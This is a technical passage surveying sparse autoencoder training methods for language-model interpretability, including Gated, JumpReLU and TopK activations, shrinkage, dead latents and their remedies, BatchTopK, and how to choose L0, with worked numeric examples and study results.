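The middle term is the L1 penalty, which lowers the gate values and on its own would close every gate. The last term counteracts this by penalizing the error in x̂_gate, the reconstruction the decoder produces when it uses the positive gate values as activations. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the dictionary.

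The gate values shrink just as the activations of an L1 SAE do. With λ = 0.4, an input of 1.0 still gives a gate value of 0.8, but the SAE uses only the sign of that value, so the 0.8 never reaches the output. The magnitude is a separate value with no penalty on it, and training can bring it to the correct 1.0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, so they gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs had γ close to 1 on the two models for which the researchers plotted it. At many sites, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the L1 SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. Letting the last term of the loss change the decoder made the results worse, which is some evidence that L1 pressure harms the dictionary when it can affect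 the decoder.

They also asked people to rate 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so it remains unclear whether they are more interpretable. They also raised a good objection to their main result, which is that deleting the many weak activations that inflate an L1 SAE's L0 might close part of the gap with almost no downside.

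Anthropic's team replicated the gain in June 2024. Both Gated and TopK SAEs had clearly lower error than L1 SAEs at a given L0, even though the team had spent less effort tuning them, and blind ratings of 100 latents showed no discernible difference in quality. Freezing the decoder in the last loss term did not work in the team's setup, where decoder vectors could vary in length. The vectors kept shrinking while the magnitude scales kept growing, so the team had to let that term train the decoder.

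### JumpReLU

With its shared directions, a Gated SAE is mathematically the same as an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, one that passes a number unchanged above a threshold and returns zero below it. In July 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained such an encoder directly. Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own learned threshold θ:

zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here πᵢ is the encoder's value for the latent before the activation function. In the pentagon, thresholds of 0.31 can replace the offsets of −0.31. When only feature 1 is present, its latent has a value of 1 and passes through unchanged, while the neighbouring latents, at 0.309, stay off. The reconstruction is then perfect, whereas with the offsets it was almost a third too short.

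This doesn't remove interference. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each latent is 1.309, with no offset to bring it down to 1. The reconstruction is then 31% too long, whereas the ReLU version reconstructed the same input correctly. The tradeoff is worthwhile only because features in superposition rarely occur together.

The loss is the one that researchers had wanted from the start:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0

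It brings back the problem that L0 is a count, so its slope with respect to the threshold is zero on almost every input.

The way out is to consider the average over all inputs. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few inputs whose values lie just above it. Each of them saves λ, because L0 drops by one, and adds some reconstruction error. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

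slope = (average extra error at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) measures how densely the latent's values are packed around the threshold. For an isolated latent with a correct encoder, switching off an activation of size θ adds an error of θ². With λ = 0.04 and a threshold of 0.1, each input at the edge adds an error of 0.01 and saves 0.04, so the threshold should rise. It stops where the two are equal, at the familiar cutoff of 0.2.

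Training estimates this slope from the inputs in each batch whose values fall within a narrow window around the threshold. In code, gradient descent treats the vertical jump as a steep ramp as wide as the window, which is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, on data scaled to a mean square of 1. A narrower window catches too few inputs and makes the estimate noisy, while a wider one includes inputs too far from the threshold. In their version, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. All the other weights train on reconstruction error alone, so nothing in the loss rewards smaller activations.

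The JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently preserved the model's predictions better than Gated SAEs did, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it is more efficient to train.

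JumpReLU SAEs also have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These were always fewer than 0.06% of the dictionary, but 0.06% of 131,000 latents is 79. If each of those fires on a tenth of tokens, together they add about eight active latents to an average token, which is a noticeable share of the total when L0 is below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that removing them would bring JumpReLU back to roughly the level of Gated SAEs.

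### Penalties that level off

Anthropic's team had met the same problem months earlier. Its February 2024 notes describe replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. This penalty pushes weak activations toward zero, as L1 does, but barely changes strong ones. The resulting SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but they had many more latents that fired very often, and the latents were much harder to interpret. Making the penalty stronger didn't help, and the team abandoned the tanh approach.

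By June the team was less sure that its earlier decision had been right, because frequent latents had turned up in TopK and Gated SAEs too. At an average L0 of about 37, a Gated SAE had 4,998 latents that fired on more than 0.1% of inputs, compared with 360 in an L1 SAE. The team concluded that frequent latents are common in methods that reduce shrinkage, and that they do harm mainly at high L0. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens of them fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, whereas at k = 20 the latents looked fine. Anthropic's January 2025 training recipe combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty.

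Another approach changes the penalty during training. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) penalized the sum of the activations raised to a power p, and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 as training went on. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches zero it approaches L0. Starting with a low p tended to trap training in poor solutions. This method, called p-annealing, performed about as well as Gated SAEs on models trained to play chess and Othello, and took less computation. However, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that p-annealing left only about 73% of latents alive in its experiments on Pythia-160M.

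These penalties differ in how strongly they push down activations that are already large. The table gives the slope of each penalty at two activation sizes, scaled so that any nonzero slope at an activation of 0.1 equals 1. The tanh row uses the steepness from Anthropic's 2025 recipe.

| Penalty on an active latent | Push at 0.1 | Push at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, z² | 1 | 10 |
| L1, z | 1 | 1 |
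| p-annealing at its end, z^0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| tanh(4z) | 1 | 0.002 |
| L0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinkage therefore comes from any penalty that increases with the size of an activation. For strong activations, the squared penalty increases faster than L1. The p-annealing penalty increases only a little, and an L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero activation, so it causes no shrinkage. Papers such as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) still give shrinkage as their reason for choosing TopK. It is a good reason to avoid a plain L1 penalty, but not to choose TopK over a Gated or JumpReLU SAE.

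## TopK selection, from 2013 to GPT-4 in 2024

TopK's loss has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations. TopK is much older than Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced it for small image datasets, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in June 2024.

### The k-sparse autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey wanted to see how much sparsity could achieve by itself. Earlier autoencoders combined penalties, special activation functions and random sampling, and some still did not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Their k-sparse autoencoder applies the TopK rule to its hidden units and reconstructs the input from the ones it keeps. It has no other nonlinearity, and its encoder and decoder share their weights.

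To test the method, they trained 1,000 hidden units on images of handwritten digits and passed the sparse codes to a simple linear classifier. With k = 25, it misclassified 1.35% of digits, compared with 1.60% for the best rival method and 7.20% for raw pixels. The hidden units learned small local fragments at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40. At k = 10 they learned shapes too large to serve as parts of a digit, and the error rose to 2.10%. For photographs of toys, the best k was 150.

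Makhzani and Frey also asked when a single pass through the encoder selects the right units. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary directions, ignoring sign, and let z₁ and z_k be the largest and smallest of the k true activations. The selection is correct whenever

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

Each active feature can disturb another latent's value by at most μz₁, so k active features can disturb it by at most kμz₁. If kμz₁ is at most z_k/2, every correct latent stays at or above z_k/2 and every incorrect one stays at or below it.

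This is a strict condition. With 32 equally strong features, no two directions may overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, so the guarantee says little about SAEs on language models. Selection can also really go wrong when the condition fails. In the pentagon, suppose features 1 and 3 are present at strength 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, and their sum is a short vector pointing exactly along feature 2. Latents 1 and 3 each get a value of 0.19, while latent 2, whose feature is absent, gets 0.62. TopK with k = 2 therefore keeps latent 2 and only one of the correct latents. (The L1 encoder with offsets of −0.31 does no better, since it keeps latent 2 alone.)

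### The rule and its gradients

The encoder that Gao and colleagues used for language models is

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

and the decoder is the same as before. They left out the encoder's offsets after finding that these made no difference to the final error.

Suppose an SAE has five latents whose pre-activations (the encoder's values before selection) are 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, giving 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0 and 0. Soft thresholding would have to subtract 0.9 from every value to leave only the same two latents active, which would reduce them to 1.2 and 0.5. A JumpReLU threshold between 0.9 and 1.4 would give the same result as TopK on this input. TopK is in effect a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that k latents always pass.

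Because the rule fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs only the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

For a selected latent, the slope of this loss with respect to its activation is −2dᵢ · (x − x̂), where dᵢ is its decoder direction. The slope is zero when the remaining error has no component along dᵢ, which means the latent has the right size given the others. Suppose the five directions are perpendicular, and the correct sizes for the two selected latents are 2.0 and 1.5. The first latent is too large by 0.1, so its slope is +0.2 and gradient descent lowers it. The second is too small by 0.1, so its slope is −0.2 and gradient descent raises it. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would add 0.4 to both slopes, so training would lower the second latent even though it is already too small.

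The three latents that TopK set to zero get no gradient. If the fourth latent's 0.9 is also correct, including it would reduce the squared error by 0.81, but slightly increasing its pre-activation does not change the output. The output jumps only when that value passes 1.4 and the fourth latent replaces the third, and ordinary gradient descent does not account for such jumps. JumpReLU training estimates how comparable jumps affect the average loss, while TopK training never adjusts the choice of latents directly. The choice can still improve, because the encoder direction that determines a latent's size also determines its rank.

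TopK also removes the need to constrain the length of the decoder directions. L1 SAEs need this constraint because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, but TopK has no penalty on activation size. Gao and colleagues still kept the directions at length 1 because it slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

*AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU from a small optimization problem with a vanishing L1 penalty, and TopK and JumpReLU from the same problem with an L0 penalty. It offers this difference as the reason TopK and JumpReLU perform better. This is probably only part of the reason. When Gao and colleagues corrected the activation sizes of finished L1 SAEs, those SAEs still did worse than TopK.

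### Why latents die

A latent that stops firing usually can't recover through gradient updates to its own weights. Its activation is zero on every input, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and its decoder direction gets no gradient. Its encoder gets none either, because a small change in the pre-activation leaves the activation at zero.

A latent can die in two ways. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) call a latent dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input, which can happen in both L1 and TopK SAEs. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead-by-TopK, meaning that it has positive pre-activations on some inputs but never activates because k other latents always have larger ones.

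Makhzani and Frey had already seen the problem in 2013. When they trained with k = 15 from the start, the method assigned individual hidden units to groups of images in the first few passes through the data, then kept reinforcing those units and never adjusted the rest. They solved this by starting with k = 100, which gave every unit a good chance of being selected, and lowering k to 15 over the first half of training.

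Large dictionaries make the problem of dead latents worse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three L1 SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
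| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last step multiplied the dictionary's size by eight but the number of working latents by only about four. Templeton and colleagues used the training setup from Anthropic's April 2024 notes, which had left fewer than 1% of latents dead in smaller experiments, so a low death rate at one size doesn't guarantee a low rate at another. Even with TopK, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small when they did nothing to prevent it. The reconstruction was substantially worse, and the dead latents still used computing time.

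Counting dead latents can also be misleading because it misses latents that are rarely selected. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 256. Across a million tokens, TopK selected 99% of the latents at least once, but selected 75% of them less than a tenth as often as it would have if it used all latents equally.

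### Two remedies

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents mostly with two changes. The first was to initialize the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each latent's encoder and decoder directions start out parallel. Training can then move them apart.

They don't explain why this helps, but there is a likely reason. If a latent's encoder and decoder start with unrelated random directions in a high-dimensional space, the direction the latent writes is nearly perpendicular to the input. Considered alone, an activation of z then adds about z² to the squared error, so gradient descent lowers the latent's activation whenever it fires, and the latent may fall out of the top k permanently. If both directions are the same and have length 1, the latent writes back exactly the part of the input it measured, which reduces the squared error by z².

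The second change is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE has missed. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Run the SAE normally and compute the remaining error, e = x − x̂.
2. Take the latents that have not fired for a long time, typically 10 million tokens, and select those with the largest pre-activations on this input, typically 512 of them.
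3. Decode only these latents, giving an estimate ê of the error.
4. Add a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, typically 1/32 of it.

Baker and Li say their implementation treats e as a fixed target, so this term changes only the dead latents. For example, if a single dead latent has an activation of 0.4, and the remaining error has length 0.9 and lies 60 degrees from the latent's decoder direction, the auxiliary loss is 0.61 before the factor of 1/32. It falls to 0.25 if the direction turns to match the error, and to zero if the activation then grows to 0.9. As the latent learns to respond more strongly to such inputs, it can eventually rank among the top k and resume normal training.

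AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, because the SAE has already calculated the pre-activations. On GPT-2 small, it eliminated almost all dead latents by the end of training. In the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, the two changes together left 7% of latents dead.

The gap between this 7% and the 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't show that TopK prevents dead latents, because the two SAEs differ in almost everything, including the model they were trained on. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, the L1 SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer. Those L1 SAEs used an older remedy called resampling, which resets dead latents at intervals during training. So TopK's lower error in that comparison can't come from having fewer dead latents.

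Later work mostly supports the auxiliary loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini to interpret a medical search system. AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% at k = 64, and from 14% to 2% at k = 128. The loss can still fail when L0 is low. In their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a similar loss with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs. More latents counted as dead at an average L0 of 15 than at higher values. Those latents still fired occasionally, which suggested that training had settled on a poor solution.

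An alternative is Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, which applies a tiny penalty to every latent below its threshold. This steadily pushes even dead latents toward firing. The recipe also sets the encoder's offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, which is similar to Makhzani and Frey's approach of starting with a large k.

### Latents that start out dead

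The auxiliary loss usually applies ReLU before decoding the dead latents, so a dead latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient from the loss.

Simon and colleagues found that with the same TopK settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The latents died because some of AlphaFold3's activation dimensions have large values that hardly change between inputs. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight for that dimension is +0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the latent gets −10 instead, which the other dimensions are unlikely to offset, so it probably never fires.

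They measured this with a ratio γ (unrelated to the shrinkage measure of the same name), which divides the length of the average activation by the size of the variation around it. If the SAE starts with random encoder directions and no baseline, the share of latents that are negative on all of 100,000 inputs is about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below t. At γ = 1 this is practically zero. At γ = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value, it is 39%. A similar formula for TopK, with 8,192 latents and k = 64, predicts that 98% would never be among the top 64. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the starting death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for latents that never ranked in the top k.

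Latents of the second kind tend to recover. In experiments with synthetic data at γ = 20, most of them returned within 200,000 training steps, as the latents above them shrank. The always-negative ones could recover only when the SAE's baseline b_pre learned the average activation, which was slow. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK did not speed this up. It mainly helped by stopping other latents from becoming negative during training.

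The remedy is to start the baseline at the centre of the data. On a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none were dead with a centred baseline. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times as wide captured 73. Centring failed on one genomic model, Evo1, where four directions hold 99% of the variance and few latents can rank in the top k.

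Gao and colleagues had also started their baseline at the centre, but didn't test how much this helped. It may have helped little on language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. The 2024 remedies therefore seem sound for language models but won't necessarily work elsewhere. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) proposes closing the gap in AuxK itself by replacing its ReLU with a function that passes a small fraction of each negative value. In a synthetic test, this restored a gradient to latents that had none.

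### TopK against L1

Gao and colleagues made their main comparison on GPT-2 small, using activations from the eighth of its 12 layers. They tuned the L1 SAEs by trying four learning rates and five penalty strengths. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than L1 at a given L0 and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, TopK's error also fell faster than L1's as they added latents.

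TopK's advantage was even larger when Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened. With 131,072 latents, TopK worsened the predictions less than the other designs did at a given L0. It also worsened them less at a given reconstruction error, so the errors it made seem to have been less important for prediction. Gao and colleagues found similar results on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs.

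They also tested whether the latents were easier to explain. For each latent, an automatic method called Neuron to Graph took 16 passages where the latent fired and shortened each one to the fewest tokens that still triggered it. It then checked which of those tokens could be anything at all. The result was a list of token patterns that predicts where the latent will fire. Two numbers measure the quality of such a prediction:

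- Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict.
- Precision is the share of the predicted activations that actually occur.

An explanation of a latent needs both precision and recall. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on stop" has perfect recall but low precision, because it is wrong about every other use of the word.

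At the same width and a similar L0, TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times that of L1, while its precision was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times that of L1. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, which is plausible because TopK removes the weak activations that fit no simple pattern. But the test can't detect abstract features that don't depend on particular tokens, and it doesn't show that TopK learned better directions. In another test, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. TopK generally did better here too, though this is meaningful only if the tasks correspond to features the model uses.

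TopK was also more practical because researchers could choose L0 directly instead of training at several values of λ to see what L0 each produced.

Anthropic replicated the lower error in June 2024, even without the auxiliary loss. Latents from a TopK SAE with k = 20 also scored as high on automatic interpretability as those from an L1 SAE with far higher error.

Gao and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that TopK was the best of the designs overall, held only until July 2024. That month, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a comparison in which JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK, and their TopK SAEs did use the auxiliary loss. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) took trained L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, replaced the activation function with a trainable curve and continued training. Reconstruction improved for all three at the same average L0. For the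 TopK SAEs, part of that gain may come from letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

For their largest experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. With this SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. We can't tell which abilities suffered from this single number for the whole model.

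More latents would help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of smaller GPT-4 SAEs with n latents and k active:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so adding latents can't reduce the FVU below it. At k = 32, this floor is 0.20, and the formula gives an FVU of 0.47 with 32,768 latents and 0.30 with 16.8 million. The slope also depends on k, so doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

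The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because an SAE with unlimited latents could in principle reconstruct anything. They suspected that some of the activation is close to unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2's activations. The error from a noisy component would therefore fall so slowly that it would look like a floor over the range they could test.

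*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the results, said that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents, and that many of the existing latents had no clear pattern or fired on unrelated text. In the fitted formula, halving the first term at k = 32 takes about 70 times as many latents. Going from 16.8 million latents to 1.2 billion would lower the FVU from 0.30 to 0.25, if the formula still holds that far beyond the SAEs it was fitted to.

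## The limits of a fixed k, 2024 to 2026

With k = 32, TopK uses 32 latents for a comma and 32 for a rare technical term, although the two probably involve different numbers of features. This is a drawback of choosing L0 directly. Since late 2024, researchers have raised several objections to TopK, some of which also apply to other SAEs.

### One budget for every input

Suppose an SAE with k = 2 has five latents with nearly perpendicular directions. Input A contains one feature and input B contains three. Because the directions overlap slightly, some latents get small pre-activations even though their features are absent.

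| Latent | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

On input A, TopK keeps latents 1 and 2, so latent 2 fires even though its feature is absent. On input B, it keeps latents 2 and 3 and drops latent 4, whose feature is present. Both mistakes would mislead someone reading the latents, but the missing latent adds about 0.7², or 0.49, to the squared error, while the spurious one adds only about 0.01.

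*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across the whole batch. With k = 2, it keeps the four largest activations in a batch of A and B, which are 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Input A therefore gets one latent and input B gets three, all of them correct.

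This is a problem after training, because the latents that fire on one token would depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation BatchTopK kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. If that activation was 0.70 in the example batch and 0.55 and 0.61 in two others, the threshold would be 0.62, and A and B would still get the right latents when processed separately. A trained BatchTopK SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents have the same threshold.

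Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and did less damage to their predictions. It also beat TopK at k = 16 and k = 64. Compared with JumpReLU, BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, its reconstruction error was lower at every k, but it did less damage to the predictions only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were easier to interpret.

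With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the beginning-of-sequence token. Nothing comes before this token, so its activation is always the same and one latent can reconstruct it. TopK was clearly wasting latents there, but this is the easiest possible case, and it doesn't show that BatchTopK gives more latents to more complicated text.

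BatchTopK ranks activations by size, but an input with large activations isn't necessarily complex. If input A were ten times as strong, its three nonzero values would be 10, 1.0 and 0.5. The four largest values in the batch would then be 10, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and both of TopK's mistakes would return. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme values displace latents that fire steadily at moderate strength. To filter out the rare spikes, its method first narrows each batch to a pool of candidate latents, then selects the largest activations.

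Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, likewise call BatchTopK's variation "largely incidental". They train a small network to predict a separate k for each input. Ordinary TopK gives that network no gradient, so during training they multiply each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the predicted k. They also penalize an average k above a chosen budget. An SAE can still encode information in latents with tiny nonzero weights, so in the last phase of training *SoftSAE* freezes the predictor and returns to ordinary TopK, using each input's predicted k. *AdaptiveK* (2025) has a simpler design that sets k from a linear probe's estimate of how complex a text is.

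SoftSAE and BatchTopK both divide the latents more flexibly between inputs, but the researcher still has to choose the average.

### What each rule assumes about the number of features

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) worked out what each kind of SAE assumes by interpreting its training loss in Bayesian terms. The sparsity rule acts as a prior, which specifies how likely different sets of activations are before seeing the data.

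| Rule | Number of active latents on a token |
|---|---|
| TopK | Exactly k |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with an average of k |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | Varies, with no fixed average |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Not specified; the prior is about strengths, and favors small ones |

All four rules assume that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position in a text. To test this, Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. The dimension rose steadily with position, presumably because later tokens carry more context. It stayed almost constant in a comparison signal whose statistics didn't change over time.

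If intrinsic dimension is a fair stand-in for the number of features, a k that suits the start of a document is too small for the end. TopK can't adjust because it uses the same k for every token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can activate more latents later in the text because they don't fix the number per token, but nothing in their sparsity rules encourages this.

They also proved that if k is smaller than the local dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary around a point, an SAE with low error has to switch latents between neighboring inputs. This is because a fixed set of k latents can reconstruct only a k-dimensional region. Two nearly identical inputs can then appear to have nothing in common. The dictionary with k = 1 and 360 directions around a circle is an extreme case, because it switches latents every degree.

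### When k is wrong for the whole dataset

Even if every input contained the same number of features, researchers would still have to find that number. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when that number is set slightly wrong. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features, with an average of two present per input. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on this data but held its average L0 at 1.8 instead of 2.

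Even that small shortfall caused the latents for features 1 to 4 to each include part of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they included a negative amount of feature 0, and when there was no correlation, they included none. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

A small calculation shows why training favors the mixture. Suppose two perpendicular features occur together at strength 1, but only latent 1 can fire. If it points exactly along feature 1, it misses feature 2, leaving a squared error of 1. Adding a tenth of feature 2 to its direction cuts this error to 0.80. When feature 1 occurs alone, the same tilt adds an error of only 0.01. For small tilts, the reduction in error is proportional to the tilt and the increase is proportional to its square, so some tilt always lowers the average error if the SAE sometimes has to leave out a feature that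 is present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this for TopK SAEs with any number of perpendicular features. The proof doesn't quite match their experiment, because it also predicts some mixing between uncorrelated features. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the SAE's baseline, which a trained SAE can use to supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent then helps only by indicating that there is more or less of the feature than usual, which requires a correlation.

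In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct features did at the same L0 (4.88), but it mixed features in every latent. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

The cause is different when L0 is too high. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post about similar experiments, suggests that spare latents allow several different dictionaries to reconstruct the data perfectly, so training has no reason to settle on the true one. (The post also combined a loss at a low L0 with one at a high L0, a simple form of multi-k training, and recovered the true features.)

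The right L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. Even at that L0, the latents weren't entirely clean, because a dictionary that is too narrow causes hedging.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents take in part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two perpendicular latents have a cosine similarity of 0. If each takes in 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at many values of L0 and, for each one, averaged the absolute similarity over all pairs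 of decoder directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They did this for BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 just above that also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few latents. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they think these SAEs have probably mixed their features.

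The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that an L0 below 100 was too low for these SAEs, but weaker evidence for any exact number, because some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are too low. The method also removes one of TopK's practical advantages, since researchers again have to train at many settings. A version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones.

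Anthropic's team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024, when its TopK latents looked more interpretable at k = 20 than at k = 100. Both results can be right, because a classifier uses only the most useful latents, while a person reading the dictionary also sees the bad ones.

There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, most latents seemed to mix features less than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. A BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all its latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which have one per latent, did about as badly as BatchTopK when L0 was too low but much better on the classification tasks when L0 was high. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

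### Do L1 SAEs have the same problem?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test L1 SAEs or plain TopK, though they expect plain TopK to behave like BatchTopK. Bal's SAEs all had an L0 that was too high, since an average input to the toy network contains only about 1.1 of its 22 features. As L0 rose from 4.4 to 14.7, the share of features that the L1 SAEs recovered fell from 77% to 15%. For TopK, it fell from 100% at k = 4 to 11% at k = 13. L1 didn't prevent the decline, although these SAEs also had far more latents than features, which can cause problems too.

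The evidence about L1 is indirect when L0 is too low. The pentagon's midway latent also lowers the L1 penalty, so a strong penalty should encourage the same mixing. The problem doesn't require a fixed k, because JumpReLU SAEs also have it at low L0. It seems to come from allowing too few active latents, however the SAE limits them.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

An SAE can recover a feature's direction and still miss the feature if the matching latent doesn't fire when the feature appears. Bal tested this on two TopK SAEs, a good one with k = 4 and a degraded one with k = 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and then presented the feature alone in 500 inputs. Of the 22 matched latents, 17 never fired in the degraded SAE and two never fired in the good one.

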